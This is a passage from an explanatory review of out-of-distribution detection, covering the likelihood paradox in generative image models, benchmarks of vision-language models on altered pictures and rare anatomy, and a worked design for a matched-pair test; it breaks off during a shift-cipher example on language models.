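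Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, from 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. Many detectors did not consistently beat plain classifier confidence on NINCO. Surprisingly many, including some that did well on photographs, also failed to flag simple synthetic images of the kind a camera fault might produce. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

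### The likelihood paradox

Since at least 1994, when Bishop proposed the idea, researchers had hoped to catch unfamiliar inputs by their low density.

The experiments in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* undermined that hope. They mainly used Glow, a normalizing flow, which turns random noise into an image through reversible steps, so the density of an image can be calculated exactly. The researchers trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, such as dogs, horses and trucks, and then computed likelihoods for photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

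The researchers measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image, here 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical house number has a density around 10^994 times that of a typical photograph. Yet the researchers never saw the model generate a house number.

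The same thing happened with an autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder, and with other pairs of datasets. For example, models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the effect was present throughout training. The effect was not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

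*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on an explanation in terms of entropy, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem put forward in 2022. If q is the distribution of the unfamiliar images and p is the model's distribution, then

average of −log p(x) over q = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) is the average number of bits needed to describe the unfamiliar images with a perfect model of them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the average number of extra bits needed with the wrong model, and it is never negative. If the unfamiliar images are simple enough, the sum of the two can be less than the average number of bits needed to describe familiar images with the right model.

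Glow's figures fit this account. When trained on house numbers, it uses 2.057 bits per dimension to encode new house numbers, which is a rough estimate of their entropy. The version trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389 for the same images, so the mismatch adds only about a third of a bit. That version uses 3.464 for CIFAR-10 photographs, even though it was trained on that dataset. The account also explains the asymmetry, because when a model trained on house numbers encodes photographs, the mismatch adds to their already high entropy.

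### The typicality test

If unfamiliar inputs can be too probable as well as too improbable, a detector should flag both. Nalisnick and colleagues do this by testing whether inputs belong to the model's typical set, which for a Gaussian in many dimensions excludes the point of highest density. Their test flags a batch of M inputs if

| −(1/M) × (sum of log p(x) over the batch) − H | > ε

Here H is the model's entropy, estimated by averaging −log p(x) over the training images. The threshold ε is chosen so that 99% of 50 random batches of familiar images that the model did not train on stay below it.

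With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. Larger batches help because their averages vary less, which makes small differences in likelihood detectable. But all the inputs in a batch have to come from the same source. That may be realistic for a hospital with a new scanner, but not for a public service that receives each request from a different person.

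The test cannot work if familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same likelihoods. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same likelihoods as new faces, so no batch size would separate them. Success depends on the model as well as the two datasets. With an autoregressive model trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 pictures of letters. With a variational autoencoder trained on the same data, it flagged 99% of batches of two.

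### Correcting for complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trace the paradox to how simple an image is. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels and computed the likelihood of each result under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size was −0.9 or stronger.

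Their correction subtracts the compressed size:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

L(x) is the size of the image after lossless compression, and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high score means the model needs many bits to encode the image compared with a general-purpose compressor, which suggests the image is unlike those it was trained on.

The table gives AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The third column applies typicality to single images by measuring how far an image's log-likelihood is from the average.

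| Unfamiliar images | Low likelihood | Distance from average | Complexity-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Distance from the average works for very simple images, but for faces it does worse than guessing. The complexity correction is better on every row where there was room to improve. Its weakest result is on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs much like CIFAR-10's but with 100 classes, where complexity differs little. With an autoregressive model instead of Glow, AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 0.535. (Some CIFAR-100 classes overlap with CIFAR-10's, so a perfect score would not be right either.)

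The result can also depend heavily on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, AUROC was 0.997 with a modern format called FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Someone with no unfamiliar images to test on would not know which compressor to use, although Serrà and colleagues found that better compressors tended to give slightly better results.

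### Comparing with a background model

A compressor can be treated as a very general probability model, which makes the complexity correction a comparison between two models. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train the second model instead. Their score is the log-likelihood ratio

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The background model p₀ has the same design as p but learns from corrupted copies of the training data, typically with 10% to 20% of the values replaced at random. The corruption destroys the objects and leaves general statistics, such as how much of a picture is black. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

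For an autoregressive model trained on images of clothing, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. Handwritten digits are mostly black, which explains their high likelihoods. Using the likelihood ratio instead raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.089 to 0.994. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.095 to about 0.93.

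The method needs some unfamiliar data, real or simulated, to choose the amount of corruption. It also does not reliably separate unfamiliar inputs from rare ones. The clothing pictures with the lowest ratios showed rare patterns, such as striped dresses, so a strict threshold would reject some unusual clothes that belong to the training distribution.

### Ensembles

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train several models that differ only in their random starting points. They score an input by the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

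WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) across the models − variance of log p(x) across the models

The variance penalises inputs on which the models disagree, as they might on images unlike their training data. With five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.075 to 1.00. But it was 0.504 on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, about the same as guessing.

Choi and colleagues point out that the method should not work in theory. In a simulation with Gaussian data, WAIC was highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall, so it shares the flaw of plain likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues later could not reproduce the result on house numbers, whose WAIC scores overlapped with those for CIFAR-10 or were higher. Ren and colleagues used WAIC with five models trained on clothing and got an AUROC of 0.221 on handwritten digits. The perfect score therefore seems to depend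 on unidentified details of the models or their training.

Likelihood alone works on some data. Choi and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on only legitimate credit card transactions, and its likelihood estimate detected fraud with an AUROC of 0.946. An ensemble raised this to only 0.947. A classifier also trained on fraud examples reached 0.991.

### What a perfect density model would leave unsolved

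Better models would not remove the problem entirely, because density depends on how the data are represented. Le Lan and Dinh show that this dependence undermines the typicality test as well as plain likelihood. If we represent the data so that every point has the same density, −log p(x) equals the entropy for every input, so the test's left-hand side is always zero and the test never flags anything.

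A likelihood ratio avoids this objection because a ratio of densities does not depend on the representation. But choosing the background model involves an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones. Le Lan and Dinh argue that researchers should state such assumptions openly. Their result means that detection is not guaranteed to work, but it may still work on ordinary pixels, since nobody would choose a representation designed to defeat the detector.

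### Diffusion models

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihood estimates of diffusion models. It proposes a likelihood ratio that corrects for complexity, which performed about as well as the best generative detectors of the time.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can assign a high density to images it never generates. The density can be very high in a region so thin that it contains almost no probability. For example, a model of points in three dimensions might have two clusters, one shaped like a sheet and the other like a thread. The sheet has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, and the thread has 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other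 two. If the thread holds 0.1% of the probability, the density at its centre is about ten times that at the sheet's centre, but only one sample in 1,000 comes from the thread.

The sheet has a local intrinsic dimension of two, because a point can move in two directions and stay in the dense region. The thread has a dimension of one. Simple images such as house numbers vary in fewer ways than photographs of animals and vehicles, so they resemble the thread. Kamkari and colleagues therefore classify an image as familiar only if both its likelihood and its estimated local dimension are high. The method needs only one trained flow or diffusion model, and it matched or beat the best detectors built on the same models.

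This account also explains why the paradox affects only simpler images. If the high density were spread over more dimensions, that region would contain a lot of probability, and the model would generate images from it. The account doesn't explain why the thin region includes house numbers in particular. For flows, Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier findings that these models focus on local pixel patterns, which very different images can share.

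Many detectors for diffusion models use reconstruction error instead of likelihood. They add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show why this can fail even with an ideal denoiser. On average,

error on unfamiliar images − error on familiar images = difference in difficulty + mismatch

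A denoiser's reconstruction error on a given kind of image is the sum of difficulty and mismatch. Difficulty is the error that would remain with an ideal denoiser for that kind of image. Mismatch, which is never negative, is the extra error from using a denoiser trained on something else. Suppose familiar images have a difficulty of 10 and no mismatch, while unfamiliar images have a difficulty of 4 and a mismatch of 3. The unfamiliar images then have the lower error, 7 instead of 10, so they look more familiar. The formula closely parallels the one for entropy, which suggests that replacing likelihood with reconstruction error doesn't solve the basic problem.

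*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that typicality, likelihood ratios, WAIC and the complexity correction all rely on one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. DUO draws on more of the model by measuring how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes to the noisy image in random directions. It uses familiar images to put this sensitivity and the reconstruction error on a common scale, and the final score is a weighted sum of the two.

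DUO's average AUROC across 12 pairs of collections was about six percentage points higher than that of EigenScore, the strongest earlier method, also from 2026, and DUO ran more than 30 times faster. It also had the best results on high-resolution images and on unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data. Users do not have to supply unfamiliar images, but the method still makes an assumption of the kind Le Lan and Dinh describe. It chooses which layer of the network to measure by checking which one best separates upright images from rotated and flipped copies. That may be a poor guide for images with no natural orientation, such as many microscope slides.

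These benchmarks test whether a method can detect that an image comes from another collection, but users usually want to know whether the output will be wrong. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) tests that more directly for models that make scientific predictions. It uses a diffusion model to estimate the joint likelihood of an input and the prediction made from it. After 500 passes through the training data, this likelihood clearly correlated with the size of the prediction error. The correlation was weaker earlier in training, so likelihoods from a poorly trained diffusion model could be falsely reassuring.

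### Perplexity

For text, the usual score is perplexity, which measures how improbable each token is on average:

perplexity = p(text)^(−1/n)

where n is the number of tokens. With the probabilities in the earlier example, "snow is white" has a likelihood of 0.0002 over three tokens, so its perplexity is about 17. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. "Snow is purple" has a perplexity of about 171. Because the formula averages over tokens, long texts no longer score as less probable just for being long.

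However, averaging does not correct for simplicity. The repetitive text that Dorman and colleagues got from a small language model has low perplexity for much the same reason that an all-black image has high density. Once the pattern is established, each new piece is easy to predict.

Ren and colleagues ran a related test on DNA, which a model can read one letter at a time, like text. They trained an autoregressive model on fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Every fragment had 250 letters, so likelihood and perplexity rank them in the same order. Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the proportion of a fragment's letters that were G or C, which unrelated bacteria can share. Comparing the likelihood with that of a background model raised AUROC to 0.755, so an unknown fragment received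 a more anomalous score than a known one about three times in four. Bacteria genetically further from the training classes were easier to detect.

DNA has only four letters, and the model was far smaller than a modern language model, so this is indirect evidence about prompts. But the same confusion is likely in ordinary language, because perplexity reflects wording as well as content. Spelling mistakes can raise the perplexity of a simple request, and a question about an obscure person can have low perplexity if its wording is common, even if the answer appeared only once in the training data. Ren and colleagues suggest that text also has a background of very common words and a smaller part that carries the meaning, though they did not test their method on text.

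## Testing models that answer questions about images

Researchers can grade a vision-language model's answers directly instead of using a likelihood to infer whether it handles an input poorly. They often use pairs of images. Some tests pair two similar photographs for which the same question has opposite answers. Others pair a typical case with an atypical one, such as a hand with five fingers and a hand with six.

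### Ordinary photographs with opposite answers

A model can score well on some question-answering tests without seeing the images. In MME, a popular test, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time. For *NaturalBench*, researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half the questions and answers from each of six popular tests, without the images. On the other half, it scored well above chance and sometimes matched a small vision-language model trained with the images.

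To rule this out, the researchers built a test in which every question comes with two photographs that require different answers. They worked in four steps:

1. Find two captioned photographs that CLIP or BLIP-2, a similar network, mismatches, meaning that it scores a photograph as closer to the other one's caption than to its own.
2. Discard the pair if one caption would fit both photographs. About 1,200 of the first 2,000 pairs survived.
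3. Give ChatGPT the two captions and have it write two questions. The answer to one is "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and the answer to the other is the reverse. (Some questions offer two named options instead.)
4. Show each question and photograph to two people, who may also choose "unanswerable". Keep the question only if both agree on the right answer.

With a second photo collection added, this produced 7,600 English question-image combinations in groups of four. Group accuracy gives a model a point only if it answers all four correctly. Random guessing succeeds on (1/2)⁴ of the groups, or 6.25%. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the individual answers right but never all four in a group.

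| | Single answers | Same question, both images | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

Models look further behind people when scored on groups than on single answers. OpenAI o3 trails people by 11 points on single answers and by 37 points on groups. A model that got each answer right 86.1% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 0.861⁴ of the groups, or 55%, which is what o3 achieved. Older models complete fewer groups than they would if their answers were independent. LLaVA-1.5 gets 68.9% of single answers right, so it should complete about 23% of the groups, but it completes 15%, as one would expect of a model that tends to repeat the same answer.

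The researchers measured this tendency by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the two possible answers. Suppose the probability of "yes" is higher than that of "no" by 0.7 for the photograph where "yes" is right and by 0.3 for the other. The model answers "yes" to both, but it would get both right if the threshold for answering "yes" were a difference of 0.5 instead of zero. When the researchers set this threshold separately for each group, so that GPT-4o gave each answer exactly twice, its group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%.

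That adjustment relies on knowing how the test pairs its images, which a user asking about a single photograph wouldn't know. It also makes guessing easier, because there are only six ways to choose two answers out of four, so random scores would get every answer right in a sixth of the groups. The 75.6% therefore shows that GPT-4o often scores the right combinations above the wrong ones, even where its plain answers are wrong, but it doesn't predict how accurate the model would be in use.

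In this test, questions about which way things face are harder for the models than questions about which things are near each other. Comparisons such as "Are the two people looking in the same direction?" are hard even for GPT-4o. The photographs are ordinary and were not selected for rare objects or scenes, so the errors alone do not show that models are weak on rare inputs.

### Altered pictures of familiar things

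To test models on atypical inputs, researchers need pictures that differ from typical ones in a known way. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed one defining detail of well-known things and asked models to count that detail. They used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Other pictures show altered car and shoe logos, flags with an extra or missing star or stripe, chess sets with a piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra row. The team checked the generated images by hand.

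The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", and came in two wordings. To check that the models knew the originals, Vo and colleagues first showed them 66 unaltered images, and all five models answered every question correctly. On the altered images, the team also recorded the bias rate, the share of answers that match the usual fact, such as four legs for a puma.

| Subject | Mean accuracy of the five models |
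|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.12% |
| Logos | 6.13% |
| Flags | 9.25% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.87% |
| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |

Mean accuracy over the seven subjects was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers matched the usual fact. Accuracy on the illusions was 50.87%, which is no better than guessing because they require a yes-or-no answer. On the altered illusions alone, accuracy was 23.74%.

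Some of these tasks are hard for other reasons. Counting the lines on a Go board is laborious, for example, and people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark. The animals are better evidence, because three or five legs are easy to count. The models also did badly on simpler yes-or-no questions about whether the usual fact held, such as whether a five-legged puma is "an animal with 4 legs". They were right only 25.11% of the time over all subjects, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

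*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of images, covering 379 subjects in 17 categories. An image generator made a realistic picture of a familiar subject and then changed the number of one part, for instance by giving a rabbit four ears, while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. People checked every picture and sent failures back for another attempt. Most of the counts are small, so that counting itself should rarely be the difficulty.

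On multiple-choice questions, 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are based on majority votes among 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds. A single person in a hurry would probably score a little lower, but that could not account for the 48-point gap on the altered pictures.

The models gave the usual count in 39.1% of their answers to altered pictures and some other wrong count in 11.4%. Poor counting alone would have produced more varied errors. Removing the answer options barely changed accuracy, which was 90.9% and 46.8% without them, so the options did not cause the problem either.

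A model's accuracy on normal pictures is a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures.

Missing parts misled the models more than added ones. The models gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures where the generator had removed a part, such as one of four legs, and for 22–36% of pictures where it had added one. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) also reports that models often describe an essential part as visible when it has been removed.

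The rise from about 2% on animals' legs to 49.5% across these pictures does not measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the newer models were also tested on more conspicuous changes, some as blatant as a giraffe with five heads.

### Rare anatomy in real scans

Users are unlikely to send a model a photograph of a five-legged puma, but hospitals do see patients with horseshoe kidneys and extra fingers. Mayer and colleagues used 100 real images of atypical anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy, including X-rays, ultrasound, MRI scans and photographs. The same 34 questions apply to both sets and require little medical knowledge, such as how many kidneys a scan shows or on which side of the body the tip of the heart lies. The team removed markings that revealed the answers.

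For comparison, three medical students with little experience of radiology answered the same questions.

| | Typical anatomy | Atypical anatomy | Usual answer given for atypical anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |
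| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |

Of the 25 models, GPT-5 scored highest on atypical anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on typical anatomy but below average on atypical anatomy. The models answered "two" in 96% of cases when the two kidneys were fused into one, and "five" in 74% of cases when a hand had extra fingers.

MedGemma 4B is a medical model with the same architecture as Gemma 3 4B, a general model. It scored 26 points higher than Gemma on typical anatomy but four points lower on atypical anatomy. Medical training seems to have taught it what bodies usually look like without improving its ability to detect when one differs.

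The matching is looser than in an edited pair, because the two images show different patients and often come from different equipment. The students also did eight points worse on the atypical images, which suggests they are somewhat harder to read. The models' mean accuracy fell by 43 points, so the extra difficulty explains only a small part of the drop. However, there are very few images for each condition, and the question about the heart has only four atypical ones.

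Mayer and colleagues found the opposite on a small set of questions about treatment, where three models did much better on atypical than on typical anatomy. These models tended to pick the more cautious option, which was right for the atypical patients and wrong for the typical ones. On a test made up only of rare cases, they would have appeared to recognise the anatomy.

When two images differ in only one edited detail, researchers can isolate the cause of an error. Alzahrani and colleagues consider this exceedingly difficult with natural photographs. But edited images don't show whether the same failure occurs on inputs that people really submit. Mayer and colleagues show that it does, at least for anatomy, and the errors take the same form in both settings.

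### Why models give the usual answer

A preference for the usual answer can raise average accuracy. Suppose a model's visual reading of a scan is right 95% of the time, whether the kidneys are fused or separate. Among 100,000 patients, about 200 have a horseshoe kidney. The reading is "fused" for 190 of them and for 4,990 (5%) of the other 99,800. Only 190 of these 5,180 readings are correct, so "two kidneys" is more likely to be correct even when the reading is "fused".

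If the model's visual reading were right 99.99% of the time, about 200 of 210 "fused" readings would be correct, and the model should rely on the image. Training that rewards average accuracy therefore favours the usual answer unless the visual reading is extremely reliable. People's near-perfect scores on altered pictures show that such reliability is possible.

The models appear to have much of the visual information they need. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision-language models' image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers, and it identified animals' leg counts with 95.26% accuracy. By the calculation above, a strong enough expectation would still outweigh evidence this accurate.

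Alzahrani and colleagues measured two models' attention to the part being counted. It was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, by 35.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% in Gemma-3-4B. They then artificially strengthened attention to that part in 14 models, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.3 points on average. This gain is an upper bound because they marked the part by hand and chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Weak attention therefore explains some of the errors, but strengthening it corrected few of them.

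In medical images, the image encoder may already lose some information. Mayer and colleagues found that image encoders represented typical and atypical versions of the same body part much more similarly than they represented different body parts. But their method averaged over the whole image, which could have blurred a small detail such as an extra finger.

Models seem to give the usual answer because they recognise the subject. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture alone is enough to prompt the usual answer. Vo and colleagues raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% by removing backgrounds. But for flags and game boards, this changed the picture substantially, so the gain cannot all come from removing a misleading setting.

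Text can still strengthen an expectation or create a new one. Adding the subject's name to an altered picture, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, lowered accuracy by two to six points. When Mayer and colleagues falsely told models in the prompt to expect atypical anatomy, the models failed on the typical images instead. A mistaken note in a patient's file could mislead a model in the same way.

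### Larger models, warnings and longer reasoning

None of the usual ways to improve a model's answers closed the gap in these three tests.

| | Altered animals, logos and boards | Altered counts | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Worse in two model families | Better in most families | No change in one family |
| Warnings in the prompt | Marginal gain | Gain of 4.3 points | Gains of 4 to 14 points for seven models, loss of 6 for one |
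| More reasoning | Gain up to a point, then decline | Gain of 3.8 points | Differences of 1 to 4 points |

The effect of model size depends on the test. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to do worse, with a bias rate about 1.26 times that of the smaller versions. In the tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, larger models did better in every family except Gemma-3. For rare anatomy, Mayer and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. As size increased, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.0% on typical images but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical ones.

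Warnings had a clearer but modest effect. When Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some pictures were digitally altered and to count only what was visible, mean accuracy rose to 53.8%. People did equally well with and without the warning. The prompt for the medical models included a note that an image might contain rare cases or non-standard anatomy. Vo and colleagues also showed models examples of altered subjects, such as pumas with five legs, but this did not help. Some of the models gave replies expressing doubt about the examples.

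When offered "Unsure" as an answer, leading models rarely chose it, doing so for 2.5% of atypical images and 3.1% of typical ones. When asked directly whether an image showed anything atypical, they answered yes for most images of both kinds, so neither method would help a hospital decide which scans to pass to a person. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it named the relevant variant in only 34.1% of the atypical images it flagged.

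Longer reasoning helped most with the chess sets, where the three reasoning models scored above 26% and the other two below 10%. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning grew longer, then fell. Models may reason longer on questions that are harder for them, so the decline does not prove that reasoning too long causes errors.

When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools to crop and enlarge pictures with code, its accuracy rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%. The model used the tools for fewer than a third of the questions, but its accuracy kept rising when it used them for longer.

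These results cover models released up to mid-2026. The newest models in the three comparisons are Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, and GPT-5.6 Luna. Alzahrani and colleagues tested both with reasoning switched off. Vo and colleagues found GPT-5 and Grok-4 about as biased as the five older models. It is still unclear how far the strongest models of late 2026 have reduced the gap when they can use reasoning and tools.

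### Rare names and wide coverage

In the matched tests, the subject is familiar and one detail is unusual. The subject itself can also be rare in the model's training data, such as an obscure building. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name what a picture shows, from common things to rare ones, without further reasoning.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, created the WorldVQA test. Its *Introducing WorldVQA* describes 3,500 image-question pairs in nine categories, divided into common and rare knowledge. Generic labels, such as "church" for a particular church, do not count as correct. Even the best models often scored below 50% on the rare part. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* reports that no model reached 50% overall when the test appeared, and that every model expressed high confidence even in wrong answers.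 LLM Stats' *WorldVQA* lists a single result, 46.3% for Kimi K2.5.

These errors have a different cause from a miscounted leg. A model can count six fingers without having seen such a hand before, but it can name an obscure building only if it has memorised the name, perhaps from a single example, as in Feldman's theory. The common and rare subjects also differ in more than how often they appear in training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of rarity.

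Scores on different parts of this test should not be mixed. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026), for example, uses only the 1,874 questions in English.

Other researchers try to cover as much of the visual world as possible. Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, had a language model help them list 2,000 visual concepts, from crabs and comedy shows to shopping-cart pages, and found one image for each. They preferred cluttered scenes to close-ups. To check that the collection was varied, they turned the images into features and computed the effective rank:

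effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the features' total variance that lies along direction i. If all the variance lies along one direction, the result is 1, and if it is spread equally over ten directions, the result is 10. The collection usually came first or second among the nine tests compared, depending on which network supplied the features. Twelve volunteers who compared panels of 100 images also judged it the most varied.

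Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 15 models, with 64.0% on questions with four options. GPT-5.4 scored 58.2% at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.7%. More reasoning did not always help here either. GPT-5.4 did better in every domain with a little reasoning than with none, but with more reasoning its accuracy on living things, documents and academic images levelled off or fell.

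The scores are low partly by design, because the annotators revised each question until at least one leading model got it wrong. Many of the concepts are common, so the test's wide coverage doesn't mean that its images are rare. Model scores on this test had an average correlation of 0.94 with scores on three other tests. This is slightly lower than the average for each of the other tests, but high enough that the variety of images hardly changes which models look best.

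To build *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in a graduate course in October 2025 for questions that seemed easy to people but that leading chatbots got wrong. About 43 of the 235 questions they kept (18.2%) combine an image with text. On those, GPT-5 scored 37.8%, GPT-5.5 scored 58.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9%. Counting things in pictures was among the weakest skills, and no model got more than 57% of the counting questions right.

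The increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 probably overstates the progress. The students chose questions that the chatbots of 2025 had failed, which lowers the scores of models from that time. The test also has so few questions that each score has a standard error of six or seven points. Santelmo and colleagues did not measure how well people do, so the claim that the questions are easy for people is based on the judgement of the students and the team.

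### A matched-pair test, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model recognises horseshoe kidneys. A small matched test could work as follows.

1. Choose a question whose answer anyone can check and which differs between the two conditions, such as "How many separate kidneys does this scan show?"
2. Collect 200 scans of horseshoe kidneys by diagnosis, without adversarial filtration.
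3. Match each with a scan of two separate kidneys from a patient of similar age, taken on the same type of scanner. Remove any labels that reveal the answer.
4. Have several people answer the question for every scan, under the same conditions as the model.
5. Put the question to the model in a new conversation for each scan, and note whether each wrong answer is the usual one.
6. Ask a control question about the same scans that has nothing to do with kidneys, such as whether the liver is visible. If accuracy on this question is also lower for the atypical scans, they are harder images in general.

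Imagine that the 200 pairs come out like this:

| | Horseshoe kidney right | Horseshoe kidney wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate kidneys right | 70 pairs | 90 pairs |
| Separate kidneys wrong | 10 pairs | 30 pairs |

The model is right on 160 typical scans (80%) and 80 atypical ones (40%). The gap of 40 points comes entirely from the 100 pairs in which it got one scan right and the other wrong: (90 − 10)/200. The standard error of the gap is

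√(90 + 10 − (90 − 10)²/200) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.041

or about four points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 32 to 48 points. If people scored 95% on the typical scans and 92% on the atypical ones, greater difficulty would plausibly explain about three of the 40 points.

The model got both scans right in 70 pairs, or 35%. Scoring by pair guards against fixed answers, because a model that always answered "two" would score 100% on the typical scans but zero on pairs.

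The hospital would need to check the two accuracies separately. With one horseshoe kidney in 500 patients, the average error would be 0.998 × 20% + 0.002 × 60%, or 20.08%. If the model recognised every horseshoe kidney, the average would fall only to 19.96%.

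## Testing language models on improbable text and tasks

Language models can favour familiar text when they decode a scrambled message, count the items in a list or recall a birthday, much as models favour the usual answer with pictures. In text, four things can be rare: the words of the prompt, the words of the correct answer, the task, and the fact that a question asks about. These do not all affect accuracy equally.

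### Why probability should affect a next-word predictor

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, start from the fact that language models learn to predict the next word of internet text, which is called autoregression. (A longer preprint, *Embers of Autoregression*, appeared in 2023.) They expect a model to be more accurate when the input, the correct output or the task is probable, even when a fixed rule determines the answer and probability should be irrelevant.

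Their running example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. The version called rot-13 moves each letter 13 places, so "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq". A model that decodes a message is looking for the most probable output given the input, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) ÷ P(input)

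P(input) is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate is the one with the largest product of P(input | output), the likelihood, and P(output), the prior. For a perfect decoder, the likelihood of "punagrq" given "changed" is zero, and the prior makes no difference. But a neural network rarely produces a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the word comes from a sentence about names that someone chanted "for security reasons", and the model has these values:

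| Candidate | Likelihood of "punagrq" | Prior in this sentence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| chanted | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| changed | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0020 |

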